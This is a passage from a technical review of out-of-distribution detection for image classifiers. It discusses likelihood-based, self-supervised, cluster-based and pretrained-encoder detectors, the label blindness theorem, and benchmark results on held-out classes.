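Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of statistic. In the Gaussian example, the grey image has a highly atypical length, 0 instead of about 55, but the average of its values, also 0, is perfectly typical. An image with every value at 1 has the right length, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. DoSE reduces this problem by combining statistics, but someone still has to choose them, and an OOD image that matches the training data on all of them will go undetected.

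### Pixels instead of content

Typicality can't explain the last column of the table, where all three scores are close to chance. CIFAR-100 shows different objects from CIFAR-10 in similar kinds of photos. Even with batches of 150 images, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100. The two collections contain different images and almost entirely different classes, although Nalisnick and colleagues mistakenly describe CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100 when they call this result unsurprising.

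A better explanation is that the models mainly learn how pixels relate to their neighbours, which is much the same in both collections. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn local pixel correlations and transformations that aren't specific to the training images. Changing the design of the flow's layers steered it towards learning the content of the images and improved detection. They also found that properties that help flows generate sharp images can hurt detection.

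The two diagnoses are compatible. House numbers presumably never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, so their true density should be close to zero, and the high density Glow assigns them is an error. Ganguly and colleagues cite Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath for this point about misestimated likelihoods. A typicality test helps with house numbers because the wrong values are unusually high, but it has nothing to detect when the wrong values are ordinary, as with CIFAR-100.

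### Likelihood ratios

If the background of an image dominates its likelihood, a detector could try to subtract the background's contribution. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that, for a model trained on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels in an image. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so the model gave them higher likelihoods than the clothes.

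Their remedy takes three steps:

1. Train a generative model on the ID images.
2. Replace a random share of the pixels in each training image, usually 10% to 20%, with random values. Train a second model of the same design on the results. The noise destroys the objects but leaves the general background statistics, so this is the background model.
3. Score an image by log p(x) under the ID model minus log p(x) under the background model.

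Suppose the ID model gives a shirt a log-likelihood of −300 for the background and −700 for the shirt, and the background model gives −300 and −900. The score is the difference between the two totals, 200. For a digit, both models might give −100 for the background and −500 for the strokes, for a score of 0. The shirt has the higher ratio even though its likelihood is lower (−1,000 against −600). Ren and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, and AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% when they scored images by the ratio instead of the likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, it rose from 9.5% to 93.1%.

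The most realistic test used bacterial DNA, with ten bacterial classes known before 2011 as ID and classes discovered after 2016 as OOD. Likelihood had an AUROC of 62.6% and depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C in a sequence. The likelihood ratio reached 75.5%, compared with 63.4% for MSP and 52.5% for Mahalanobis, which both need labels, and 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. However, the ratio's settings were chosen using a validation set that included other OOD data, namely bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016.

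The method has not transferred reliably. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for images. Morningstar and colleagues tried Glow instead, and AUROC on house numbers stayed at 6.4%. Ganguly and colleagues list 64.2% for the same pair of datasets, also with Glow models. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that both models must capture the background equally well, and proposes correcting for image complexity, which needs no second model. *Resultant* (2024) works out that the subtraction widens the gap between the average ID and OOD scores only if the background model gives OOD images a higher average log-likelihood than ID images. Nobody can check this condition without OOD data.

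### A worse model can be a better detector

These repairs are based on the assumption that likelihood is the right score but has a flaw to correct. Li and colleagues argue that it is the wrong score even when the model is perfect, because a detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD. That probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), which can't be determined from the ID density alone.

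They give a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2 and variance 1. The true ID density is equally low at x = 2 and x = −2, so a detector that uses it flags both. But x = 2 is about 7 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one, while x = −2 is about 400 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one.

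To calculate the density's AUROC, let X be a random ID input and Y a random OOD input. The density ranks them correctly when |X| < |Y|, which is the same as (Y − X)(Y + X) > 0. The two factors are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. They have the same sign with probability 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855, so the AUROC is 85.5%.

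If we score the same inputs with a Gaussian whose mean is far below zero, its density falls as x rises across all the data. It therefore ranks a pair correctly whenever X < Y, which has probability 0.921. This is also the best possible AUROC, because the true ratio increases with x. Moving the mean to just −1 gives an AUROC of 0.919. As the mean goes to minus infinity, the fit to the ID data worsens without limit while detection approaches its optimum.

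The improvement depends on the OOD inputs lying to the right. If they came from a Gaussian with mean −2, the shifted model would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the true density would still have 85.5%. If both sides were equally likely, the shifted model would average 50%. The example proves that a better fit can mean worse detection, but someone who knows nothing about the OOD inputs would still be wise to choose the true density.

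Li and colleagues' point about coordinates is harder to answer. Recording a measurement on a different scale changes the density but not the ratio. If we store eˣ instead of x, the true density of the stored values ranks inputs as a Gaussian centred on −1 would, and AUROC is 91.9%. If we store e⁻ˣ, the ranking is that of a Gaussian centred on 1, halfway between the two groups, and AUROC is 50%. The inputs and their true distribution are the same in all three cases.

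*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) concludes that the likelihood ratio is the principled method and that density is a special case of it. Scoring by density amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, and what counts as even depends on the coordinates. On this view, Ren and colleagues' background model is a guess at what OOD inputs look like, and whether a ratio works depends on how good that guess is.

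The conflict between fit and detection also appears in trained models. Li and colleagues trained flows of different sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit detected poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit improved. A model can also learn too much detail. In a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided into 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captured the breeds perfectly would rate every dog as much more unusual than any cat, which wouldn't help it detect airplanes.

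### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. To use it as a detector, we add noise to a test image, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. This relies on the model restoring familiar kinds of image well and pulling unfamiliar ones towards the training data. In 2023, Graham and colleagues proposed a detector based on denoising, and Liu and colleagues proposed one based on inpainting, in which the model fills in a hidden part of the image.

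The amount of noise matters. With very little noise, the model can restore almost any image from what remains visible. With a lot of noise, it has to generate details even for ID images, so their reconstructions also differ from the originals.

Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, using its denoising loss as the score. It did reasonably well on the nature photos of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them, which may explain the failure. A model that has learned to continue edges and repeated patterns can presumably do so in a photo of woven cloth as well as in a photo of a dog. This resembles the failure of flows, but a test of one model with one score isn't enough to judge how well the detectors from 2023 work.

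### Rotation prediction and contrastive learning

A self-supervised detector trains its encoder on a surrogate task instead of modelling the pixels. The task only has to be hard enough that solving it requires useful features.

Hendrycks and colleagues applied rotation prediction to OOD detection in 2019. The surrogate task is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Learning where a horse's legs are, for example, helps the network recognise when a horse is upside down. At test time, the detector rotates the new image by the same four angles and checks how confidently the network identifies each one. Low confidence suggests an unfamiliar kind of object. The method needs images with a natural upright position, which satellite photos and microscope slides don't have.

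Contrastive learning uses a different task, matching altered copies of the same image:

1. Take a batch of images and make two randomly altered copies of each, for instance by cropping them and changing their colours.
2. Compute features for all the copies, and measure the similarity of each pair by the cosine of the angle between their features.
3. For copies i and j of the same image, compute the loss −log [exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k)/τ)], where k runs over every copy except i, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

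The fraction in step 3 is a softmax probability, so the task is again classification, this time of which candidate is the other copy of the image. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there are three wrong candidates, each with a similarity of 0.1. If the true match has a similarity of 0.9, its probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If its similarity is only 0.5, the loss rises to 0.85. Training to reduce this loss therefore makes copies of the same image more similar to each other than to other images.

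The label-free detector SSD trains its encoder this way and then applies the Mahalanobis score, using clusters of training images instead of classes.

CSI, which Tack and colleagues published in 2020, changes the training instead. It also makes strongly altered copies, such as ones rotated by 90 degrees, and treats them as different images, pushing their features away from the original's. The rotated copies act as artificial OOD examples, so the features have to reflect the change.

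*Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) collects results for several of these methods with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The figures are AUROC in percent. The two LSUN columns use the same kind of scene photos, shrunk in different ways.

| Detector | SVHN | LSUN, original resizing | LSUN, careful resizing | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (Glow) | 8.3 | – | – | 58.2 |
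| Input complexity (Glow) | 95.0 | – | – | 73.6 |
| Rotation prediction | 97.8 | 92.8 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 97.5 | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Self-supervised features brought the largest gains on CIFAR-100, where the likelihood methods had been weakest. CSI's 89.2% is close to what MSP and the nearest-neighbour score reach with a labelled classifier on OpenOOD's near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, although that test also includes a second dataset. The LSUN columns are a reason for some caution about older results, because the original resizing left artefacts in the images. With cleaner copies, rotation prediction lost 11 points and CSI lost 7, so the detectors had partly been responding to the resizing.

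These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2024, *Forte* reported 97.6% on CIFAR-100 using frozen pretrained encoders, against 56.9% for DoSE.

### How alterations determine what features ignore

Contrastive training penalises an encoder for giving different features to two altered copies of the same image. If the alterations include random colour changes, the encoder becomes less sensitive to colour, and the detector may then miss a purple flower that differs from the known ones only in colour. Random cropping similarly makes the encoder less sensitive to position and size. Rotation would make it less sensitive to orientation if rotated copies counted as matches, but CSI treats them as different images, which makes its features more sensitive to orientation.

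Whoever designs the alterations therefore makes some of the decisions that would otherwise be made by labelling the data. Cohen and colleagues describe alterations as a way to guide a model to ignore nuisance variation. Whether colour is a nuisance depends on the task. Colour is probably a nuisance when telling trucks from horses, but not when judging whether fruit is ripe.

An encoder can also lose a property that no alteration targets. Yang, Yu and Desell apply the information bottleneck to self-supervised learning, with the surrogate task replacing the class label. A fully compressed encoder then drops whatever the task doesn't require. If that includes the difference between the classes, detection of adjacent OOD data gets worse.

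In theory, the same reasoning applies to domain features. In a dataset of only X-rays, being an X-ray doesn't help to tell one image from another, so training with a contrastive loss doesn't encourage a model to keep that property any more than training with diagnosis labels does. Training a generative model does encourage it, because the model has to account for every pixel. This may give likelihood-based detectors an advantage on single-domain data, although the CIFAR-10 experiments can't test that.

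### Clusters as substitute classes

Cohen and colleagues take a more direct route and create the missing labels. Their method has two stages. The first uses SCAN, an existing algorithm for clustering images:

1. Train an encoder by contrastive learning, and find the nearest neighbours of each training image in its features.
2. Train a classifier to assign every image to one of K clusters. The loss rewards it for putting neighbours confidently in the same cluster and for keeping the clusters equal in size, which prevents it from putting everything in one.
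3. Improve the clusters by self-training, in which the classifier learns from its own assignments.

In the second stage, Cohen and colleagues use the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. They take a network pretrained on a large outside dataset and train it further to predict these labels. Further training can erase useful knowledge from the pretraining, so they average the network's weights from different points in training. A test image's score is its distance to the nearest training image. They avoid the Mahalanobis score because images in the wrong cluster would distort its covariance matrix.

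With the original pretrained features, the nearest training images to an OOD photo came from several classes, each resembling the photo in some respect. After training on the pseudo-labels, the neighbours tended to come from a single class and were less similar to the photo, which made the photo easier to detect. Applying the clustering loss directly to the pretrained network made its features worse. SCAN's own features, learned without any pretraining, often matched or beat the best self-supervised detectors of the time.

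The detector needs no labels, but its second stage trains an ordinary classifier, which can discard properties that don't help separate the clusters. The clusters may also divide the data differently from the classes that matter to the user. Cohen and colleagues note that clustering methods that learn their own features tend to group images by nuisance properties, and that careful alterations and contrastive training only reduce this tendency. If the clusters separate photos by background, training on them will teach the network to distinguish backgrounds.

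## When does a detector without labels miss a new class?

Substitutes for labels other than clusters can also teach a network the wrong differences. Suppose an encoder learns from unlabelled photos of people smiling and frowning, and the easiest way to solve its task is to recognise each person. It can do that from hair and face shape, so its features may not capture expression. If they don't, a surprised face gets almost the same features as the person's other photos, and no score computed from those features can reliably flag it.

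Reversing the two-property example shows this failure. The property s separated class A (mean −2) from class B (mean 2), while d had mean 0 and variance 1 in both. Suppose an input from a new class has s = 0 and d = 0. An encoder that keeps only d gives it the average value of the training data, which is the most normal value possible. The ideal classifier's log-odds are 4s = 0, so its confidence falls to 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes. If s has mean 0 and variance 1 in the new class, and d is distributed as before, softmax confidence has an AUROC of about 86%, while the encoder that keeps only d has an AUROC of exactly 50%.

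A label-free detector can miss a new class because of its features or its score, so an encoder that keeps both properties may not be enough. With a single cluster, SSD scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all the training data. The input with s = 0 and d = 0 has a distance of zero, and the AUROC of this score for the new class is below 50%. A nearest-neighbour score does better because the training data are only about a quarter as dense around that input as at the centre of class A or B.

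### The label blindness theorem

Yang, Yu and Desell treat the problem of missing features with the information bottleneck, which penalises an encoder for keeping information that its task doesn't need. They assume that an input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that x₁ alone determines the answer y₁ to the surrogate task, so H(y₁|x₁) = 0. The theorem says that if the features z are sufficient for y₁ and minimise

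L = I(x₁x₂; z) − β I(z; y₁),

then I(x₂; z) = 0. The features carry no information about x₂, or about any label that depends only on x₂. Yang, Yu and Desell call this strict label blindness.

The proof has the same steps as the one for domain feature collapse, which the same three researchers later published with two colleagues. Here x₁ replaces the class features and x₂ replaces the domain features. Information about x₂ would raise the entropy of the features without helping with the surrogate task, so features that minimise L contain none.

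A detector trained without labels keeps the features that solve its surrogate task, but it may lose the features that define the classes. This differs from domain feature collapse, in which a model keeps the class features and loses the domain features.

Someone might hope that the choice of training images would help. If a researcher trains the encoder only on smiling and frowning faces, the choice of photos depended on their expressions, and some of that information might reach the features. A lemma rules this out. When x₁ and x₂ are independent, restricting x₂ to any set S of values leaves the distribution of x₁ unchanged:

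P(x₁ | x₂ ∈ S) = P(x₁)

Yang, Yu and Desell express this with entropy. H(x₁|x₂′) is not smaller than H(x₁) for any restricted version x₂′. For example, selecting photos by expression gives no information about who is in them.

A corollary combines the two results for a class label y₂ = f₂(x₂) and an encoder trained on the surrogate task using only inputs from a chosen set of ID classes. It states that I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0. The features then have the same distribution for known and new classes, so every score computed from them has an AUROC of 50%. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to show that a detector must still make many errors when the two parts are only nearly independent, and they call this approximate label blindness.

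*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) proves an older, similar result, the no free generalization theorem. If features z′ carry less information about x than features z do, there is always some label that z helps to predict and z′ does not. Suppose a dataset has four equally common photos, one smiling and one frowning for each of two people. If z identifies the photo (two bits) and z′ only the person (one bit), "smiling or frowning" is such a label. The label blindness theorem adds a condition, stated in terms of the training task, that identifies which labels the features will miss.

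Yang, Yu and Desell correctly conclude that no single label-free detector can work for every set of labels, but the labels on which a given detector fails may be ones that nobody would use. The no free generalization theorem also applies to encoders trained with labels, since they discard information too. Training with expression labels makes an encoder more likely to keep information about expressions, but it may still discard what makes a held-out expression different if that didn't help distinguish the known expressions from each other.

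### How far the guarantee reaches

Like the domain feature collapse theorem, the corollary covers only the training distribution. That distribution contains no surprised faces, so an encoder that records only identity for smiling and frowning faces could still give an extreme output for a surprised one. A real network is unlikely to respond that strongly to a change of expression, so the corollary may still be a good guide, but it doesn't guarantee failure in the strict sense that Yang, Yu and Desell intend.

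Whether the theorem's assumptions hold also depends on the surrogate task. Rotation prediction fits them well because the training program picks the angle at random, and the position of the hair and chin shows which way up a face is. The network can therefore solve the task without encoding the facial expression.

Contrastive learning is a less clear case, because the network has to match two copies of the same photo among many others. If a batch contains Ana smiling and Ana frowning, features that record only identity make both photos equally good matches. The correct match then gets a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. Recording the expression lowers the loss, so the task needs expressions and the theorem doesn't apply. If every photo shows a different person, identity is enough for every match, and the task no longer needs expressions.

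Yang, Yu and Desell's theorem does not cover learning objectives that require all the information in the input, where I(x; y₁) = I(x; x). A model that has to reproduce every pixel of an image comes close to this case. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect generative detectors to miss new classes, although they may miss them for other reasons.

### Results on held-out classes

Yang, Yu and Desell built the adjacent OOD benchmark to test for label blindness. They randomly assign 25% of a dataset's classes to the OOD set, train on the other 75%, and repeat this with three random splits. If the surrogate task is independent of the labels, it shouldn't matter which classes they hold out, and average performance should be poor. A conventional benchmark that takes its OOD images from another dataset can hide label blindness, because those images differ from the training data in many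 ways unrelated to the labels.

They also prove that any finite training set drawn at random has a nonzero chance of lacking some class, but that chance can be negligible. With seven equally common classes and 1,000 random images, it is below one in 10⁶⁶. Their argument that nobody can sample data from the future is a much better reason to expect new classes.

The benchmark has three main datasets:

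- Faces: about 36,000 photos labelled with seven expressions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral).
- Cars: 16,185 photos in 196 classes, mostly defined by make, model and year, such as "2012 Tesla Model S".
- Food: 101,000 photos of 101 dishes. The training photos include some with wrong labels.

The labelled baseline is MSP with a ResNet-50. The label-free detectors include SimCLR, a standard contrastive learning method, and rotation prediction, both with the same kind of network. Another reconstructs hidden parts of an image with a diffusion model and compares the result with the original, either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Yang, Yu and Desell resized all images for these methods to 64 × 64 pixels.

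They also tested CLIPN, a zero-shot detector that extends CLIP with captions that describe what an image does not show. It needs the names of the known classes but no ID images. CTW ("compete to win") and ATD ("agree to differ") are two of its scoring rules. Each cell below gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in percent.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8 / 88.2 | 69.2 / 88.8 | 78.8 / 81.1 |
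| SimCLR, SSD score | 55.0 / 95.1 | 52.7 / 93.7 | 64.4 / 89.3 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0 / 95.0 | 52.5 / 94.0 | 61.1 / 91.6 |
| Rotation prediction, SSD score | 46.6 / 95.7 | 50.7 / 95.0 | 50.7 / 94.9 |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 54.7 / 94.2 | 53.8 / 93.9 | 52.9 / 94.4 |
| Diffusion, pixel error | 55.3 / 94.2 | 51.6 / 94.4 | 52.5 / 94.2 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 58.7 / 95.9 | 76.5 / 75.4 | 80.5 / 74.0 |
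| CLIPN, CTW | 47.0 / 97.3 | 65.0 / 69.4 | 70.9 / 69.1 |
| CLIPN, ATD | 44.2 / 97.5 | 81.1 / 56.6 | 84.9 / 53.9 |

On faces and cars, every detector trained without labels is close to chance. SimCLR scored 55.0% on faces, but the score varied by 4.5 points between splits, so it's hard to distinguish from guessing. Rotation prediction, which fits the theorem's assumptions best, is at or below chance on all three datasets. SimCLR does somewhat better on food, where the dishes differ more in overall appearance.

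The same kind of SimCLR detector does extremely well on far OOD data. When Yang, Yu and Desell trained it on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 99.7% and an FPR95 of 0.1%. The training had clearly produced useful features, but those features don't separate expressions. A map of which parts of one face most affected the network's output is consistent with this, because the eyebrows and mouth had little influence, though a single image is only an illustration.

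MSP, which uses labels, also misses most new expressions: at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it accepts 88.2% of the held-out expressions. It flags about 12 of every 100 such photos, compared with 5 for random guessing. On food it flags about 19 of every 100. This may be partly because, as Li and colleagues argue, confidence measures uncertainty about the label. If the classifier confidently labels a surprised face as fear, MSP accepts the photo.

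### CLIPN and its captions

CLIPN's ATD rule beats the labelled baseline by 12 points of AUROC on cars and 6 on food, and its FPR95 is far lower on both. But on faces, ATD does worse than chance and is the worst detector in the table, and no CLIPN rule exceeds 58.7% AUROC.

Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the difference to the captions in CC3M, the dataset CLIPN was trained on. Many of these captions name a dish or a car's make and model, and accompany photos much like those in the benchmark. Pictures with the word "angry" in the caption often contain no human face, and one shows a fist. Such pictures give a network little basis for associating the word with eyebrows and mouths.

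This explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at sample images and captions, not on measuring how much they reveal about the classes. CLIPN also builds on CLIP, whose training set is over a hundred times larger than CC3M and may contain many angry faces. A direct test would be to remove the captions that name cars and check whether the AUROC on cars falls. The label blindness theorem doesn't cover pretraining on captions, so CLIPN's results don't test it.

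### Missing information or weak training?

The benchmark measures detection, so an AUROC near 50% could also result from a detector that used informative features badly or an encoder that learned too little. For cars, the training set had only about 6,000 photos after the split, roughly 40 per class, and the difference between two model years may be barely visible at 64 pixels. MSP did better despite the same disadvantages, but learning from scratch may need more data without labels than with them.

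Yang, Yu and Desell chose the best SimCLR and rotation-prediction weights by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier performed on validation images. This probably favoured the label-free detectors, because such classifiers normally use class labels. If this one did, the detectors had some help from labels and were still near chance on faces and cars.

The results on CIFAR are less one-sided. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classes held out, SimCLR with the SSD score had a lower AUROC than MSP, 77.6% against 85.3%, but its average FPR95 was slightly better, 69.1% against 73.0%. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 70.2% against 78.3%. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that SimCLR is better at learning the relevant features here and that the classes look less alike. An airplane and a dog look very different, so training a network to tell images apart will teach it something about that difference. Rotation prediction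 reached about 71% on CIFAR-10 but only 48% on CIFAR-100, so whether unlabelled training captures the classes also depends on the surrogate task.

Later results show that the gap doesn't come only from small training sets. In the Domain Bench experiments, with a third of the classes held out, Yang, Kar and colleagues also tested a label-free detector, the nearest-neighbour score with a frozen DINOv2 encoder pretrained on a huge unlabelled collection. Its average AUROC on held-out classes was 65.1%, compared with 78.3% for MSP on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 75.1% for MSP on the fine-tuned DINOv2. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

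| Held-out classes of | Frozen DINOv2, no labels | MSP, ResNet-50 | MSP, fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 53.0 | 86.3 | 77.2 |
| Playing cards | 52.8 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Satellite images | 73.4 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Kidney tissue | 58.7 | 64.2 | 58.7 |
| Food | 67.5 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| Clothing | 78.4 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

The detector without labels outperforms the one with labels on clothing and roughly matches it on food, but it is near chance on butterflies and playing cards. Playing cards are a natural case for the theory because the classes are ranks and suits, and the number of small symbols on a card matters little for recognising what general kind of picture it is.

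MSP's performance on food also depends heavily on the classifier. Its AUROC was 78.8% in the 2025 benchmark and 66.4% with the ResNet-50 here, though the two experiments also differ in the share of classes held out and in the training recipe. The 12-point drop is nearly as large as MSP's 14-point advantage over SimCLR in the 2025 benchmark.

### Too much information can also hide a new class

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, give nearly the opposite explanation for missed anomalies. They say the encoder may record the relevant property, but along with so many others that it barely affects a distance score.

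In their model, normal data has d independent properties, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An anomaly shifts the mean of only one property, by Δ, and the detector flags inputs far from the centre. They prove that, at a fixed false alarm rate, the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With Δ = 3 and a 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches 85% of anomalies when there is one property, about 16% when there are 100, and fewer than 8% when there are 1,000, even though the features still contain the shifted property in full.

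The same pattern appeared in medical data. The test was to detect diabetes from up to eight measurements, adding the most relevant first, with a nearest-neighbour detector that learned only from healthy patients. Detection improved up to the fourth measurement and got worse with each one after that.

Reiss and colleagues then tested several label-free detectors on 8,040 face photos labelled for identity, head angle and expression. The detectors did well when the anomaly was an unfamiliar person or angle but struggled with expressions, much as on the adjacent benchmark. To check whether the features lacked the necessary information, the team trained a linear classifier on the same features with examples of the anomalies. Across their experiments, it detected anomalies notably better than the nearest-neighbour score did, so the features contained at least part of the information and the nearest-neighbour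 score had diluted it.

Yang, Yu and Desell do not report such a test, and their benchmark's near-chance results on faces are consistent with both label blindness and dilution. A richer encoder should help if the features lack the relevant property (label blindness), but it may make detection worse if they already contain too many irrelevant ones (dilution). *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that, because irrelevant properties can hurt detection, even a perfect pretrained model would not provide one set of features for every task. A detector would need the smallest set of properties that includes the anomalous one, and nobody can choose that set without some idea of what the anomaly will be.

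Dilution may also explain the diffusion results, which the theorem explains poorly. A new expression changes only a small part of the image, but the reconstruction error sums differences over the whole image. The model is also given half the image in a checkerboard pattern, so it might restore a surprised mouth from the visible squares around it. Better ways of using a diffusion model for detection could change the result. *DUO* (2026) reports an AUROC of 87.6% for a diffusion detector with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, where most other diffusion detectors in its comparison are close to chance. But success on this near-OOD test doesn't establish that the method would detect a new expression on a familiar kind of face.

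### Must the rule come from true labels?

Garg and Wang, in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, propose that OOD detection depends on learning a clear and consistent rule for classifying the data. In their view, the rule needn't come from true labels, and any coherent rule that a model can learn from the structure of the data may be enough, provided the model generalises it well.

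This fits the CIFAR results and the success of clusters as substitute classes, but it can't hold for every new class. A rule that sorts faces by person may be coherent and generalise to every new photo of those people, but it will also accept photos in which they look surprised, even if surprised faces are the new class. Generalising the rule better doesn't help when the new class differs from the old ones only in a property the rule doesn't use.

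### Is a missed class always a failure?

It might seem unfair to fault a label-free detector for accepting a new expression if OOD means "from another distribution" rather than "from a class absent from training".

On this benchmark, however, the two definitions mostly agree. The ID test photos come from the same collection and classes as the training photos. The held-out photos come from classes that the training distribution excludes, so a surprised face is OOD by either definition. The exceptions are photos with disputable labels. A face between fear and surprise could occur in the training distribution under the label "fear", so it would be OOD only because an annotator labeled it "surprise" instead.

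How much a miss matters depends on the definition. Under the broad definition, a new expression is one of countless possible differences, along with new lighting or a new kind of hat, and there is no reason for a label-free detector to prioritize it. Under the narrow definition, the class labels make expression the difference that counts, but a label-free detector doesn't have those labels.

Yang, Yu and Desell accept that label-free detectors suit some uses. If a system only has to tell whether a patient has any disease, treating a new disease as a familiar one does no harm. The risk is also low when the list of classes is complete. No new type of Second World War aircraft will appear, so a detector that covers every type only needs to reject pictures of other things.

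## Do large pretrained models make labels unnecessary?

Most of the label-free encoders discussed so far learned only from the ID data, so their surrogate task only required telling one face from another, or one car from another. Large pretrained models learn from millions of varied images. In a collection that mixes X-rays, cartoons and street scenes, being an X-ray helps distinguish one image from another, so training favors keeping that property. Suppose that in the two-property example the pretraining data contain values of d from −20 to 20. Recording d then helps the encoder match altered copies of an image, and an input with d = 10 later stands out from ID data that all lie close to 0.

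Pretraining on varied images doesn't help detect every kind of difference, because an encoder can match copies of random web pictures without recording small details. A broadly trained encoder also records many properties unrelated to a particular anomaly, and Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen showed that these can make the relevant one harder to detect.

A frozen encoder may also have learned from labels or captions of other images during pretraining, so a "label-free" method can still depend on relevant labelling.

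### Forte: three encoders and four statistics

Forte, the detector from Ganguly and colleagues that did so well on CIFAR-100, combines the features of three frozen encoders. One is CLIP. Another is ViT-MSN, which learned to match partly hidden views of the same image. The third is DINOv2, in which a student network learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The detector works as follows:

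1. Divide the ID images into a reference set, a calibration set and a held-out test set, and compute their features with each encoder.
2. Draw a ball around each reference image in feature space. Its radius is the distance to that image's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set.
3. Draw a ball around each test image in the same way, using its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test images.
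4. Compute four statistics for each test image. Precision is 1 if the image lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise. Density counts how many reference balls contain it, up to a constant factor. Recall is the share of reference images inside the test image's own ball. Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference image, and 0 otherwise.
5. Compute the same statistics for the calibration images and fit a density model to them, such as a mixture of Gaussians. A test image whose combination of values is rare under this model counts as OOD.

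Ganguly and colleagues borrowed the four statistics from research on image generators, where researchers use them to measure how well a set of generated pictures matches a set of real ones. The density model comes from DoSE, which fitted one to statistics of a generative model.

The table compares Forte with two label-dependent detectors on ImageNet-1K. One uses the largest logit of a linear classifier trained on frozen DINOv2 features. The other applies the relative Mahalanobis score to a transformer trained with labels. SSB-Hard is a near-OOD set of 49,000 images. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent. FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

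| OOD images | Forte | DINOv2, linear classifier | ViT-B, relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 98.3 / 5.2 | 88.4 / 41.0 | 87.3 / 46.2 |
| SSB-Hard | 95.0 / 22.3 | 77.3 / 72.9 | 72.9 / 84.5 |
| Textures | 98.0 / 5.6 | 91.8 / 34.0 | 89.4 / 37.2 |

These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of labels. Forte uses three encoders and the linear classifier uses one, and Forte computes its score from distances instead of logits. On the easier nature photos of iNaturalist, the best label-dependent detector in the comparison had an AUROC of 99.6%, almost the same as Forte's 99.7%.

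The ablation tests how much the extra encoders contribute. The ID images show ten kinds of vehicle, including ambulances, jeeps and limousines, and the near-OOD images show others, such as fire engines and tow trucks. With a single encoder, near-OOD AUROC was 88.8% for CLIP, 87.0% for DINOv2 and 82.6% for ViT-MSN. CLIP and DINOv2 together reached 91.4%, and adding ViT-MSN made no difference. FPR95 changed much more, from 61.0% with CLIP alone to 26.9% with the pair. For far OOD (cats of various sizes), every combination had an AUROC above 99%. The published class lists include minivans in both the ID and near-OOD sets. If the experiment used those lists, the near-OOD figures understate the detector's ability.

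Forte also detects changes that leave the class the same. It separated drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes from ordinary photos with an AUROC of 93.6%, and it almost perfectly distinguished knee scans in one public MRI collection from those in another. The encoders evidently keep a lot of information about style and equipment, which is consistent with the argument for broad pretraining. Under the narrow definition of OOD, however, the flagged drawings are false alarms.

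### What the other test images contribute

A test image's recall and coverage depend on the other images in the test batch, because those images determine the radius of its ball. Suppose the features lie on a line, k is 1, and the reference images are at the integers from 1 to 10. A new kind of image at 15 lies outside every reference ball, so its precision and density are 0.

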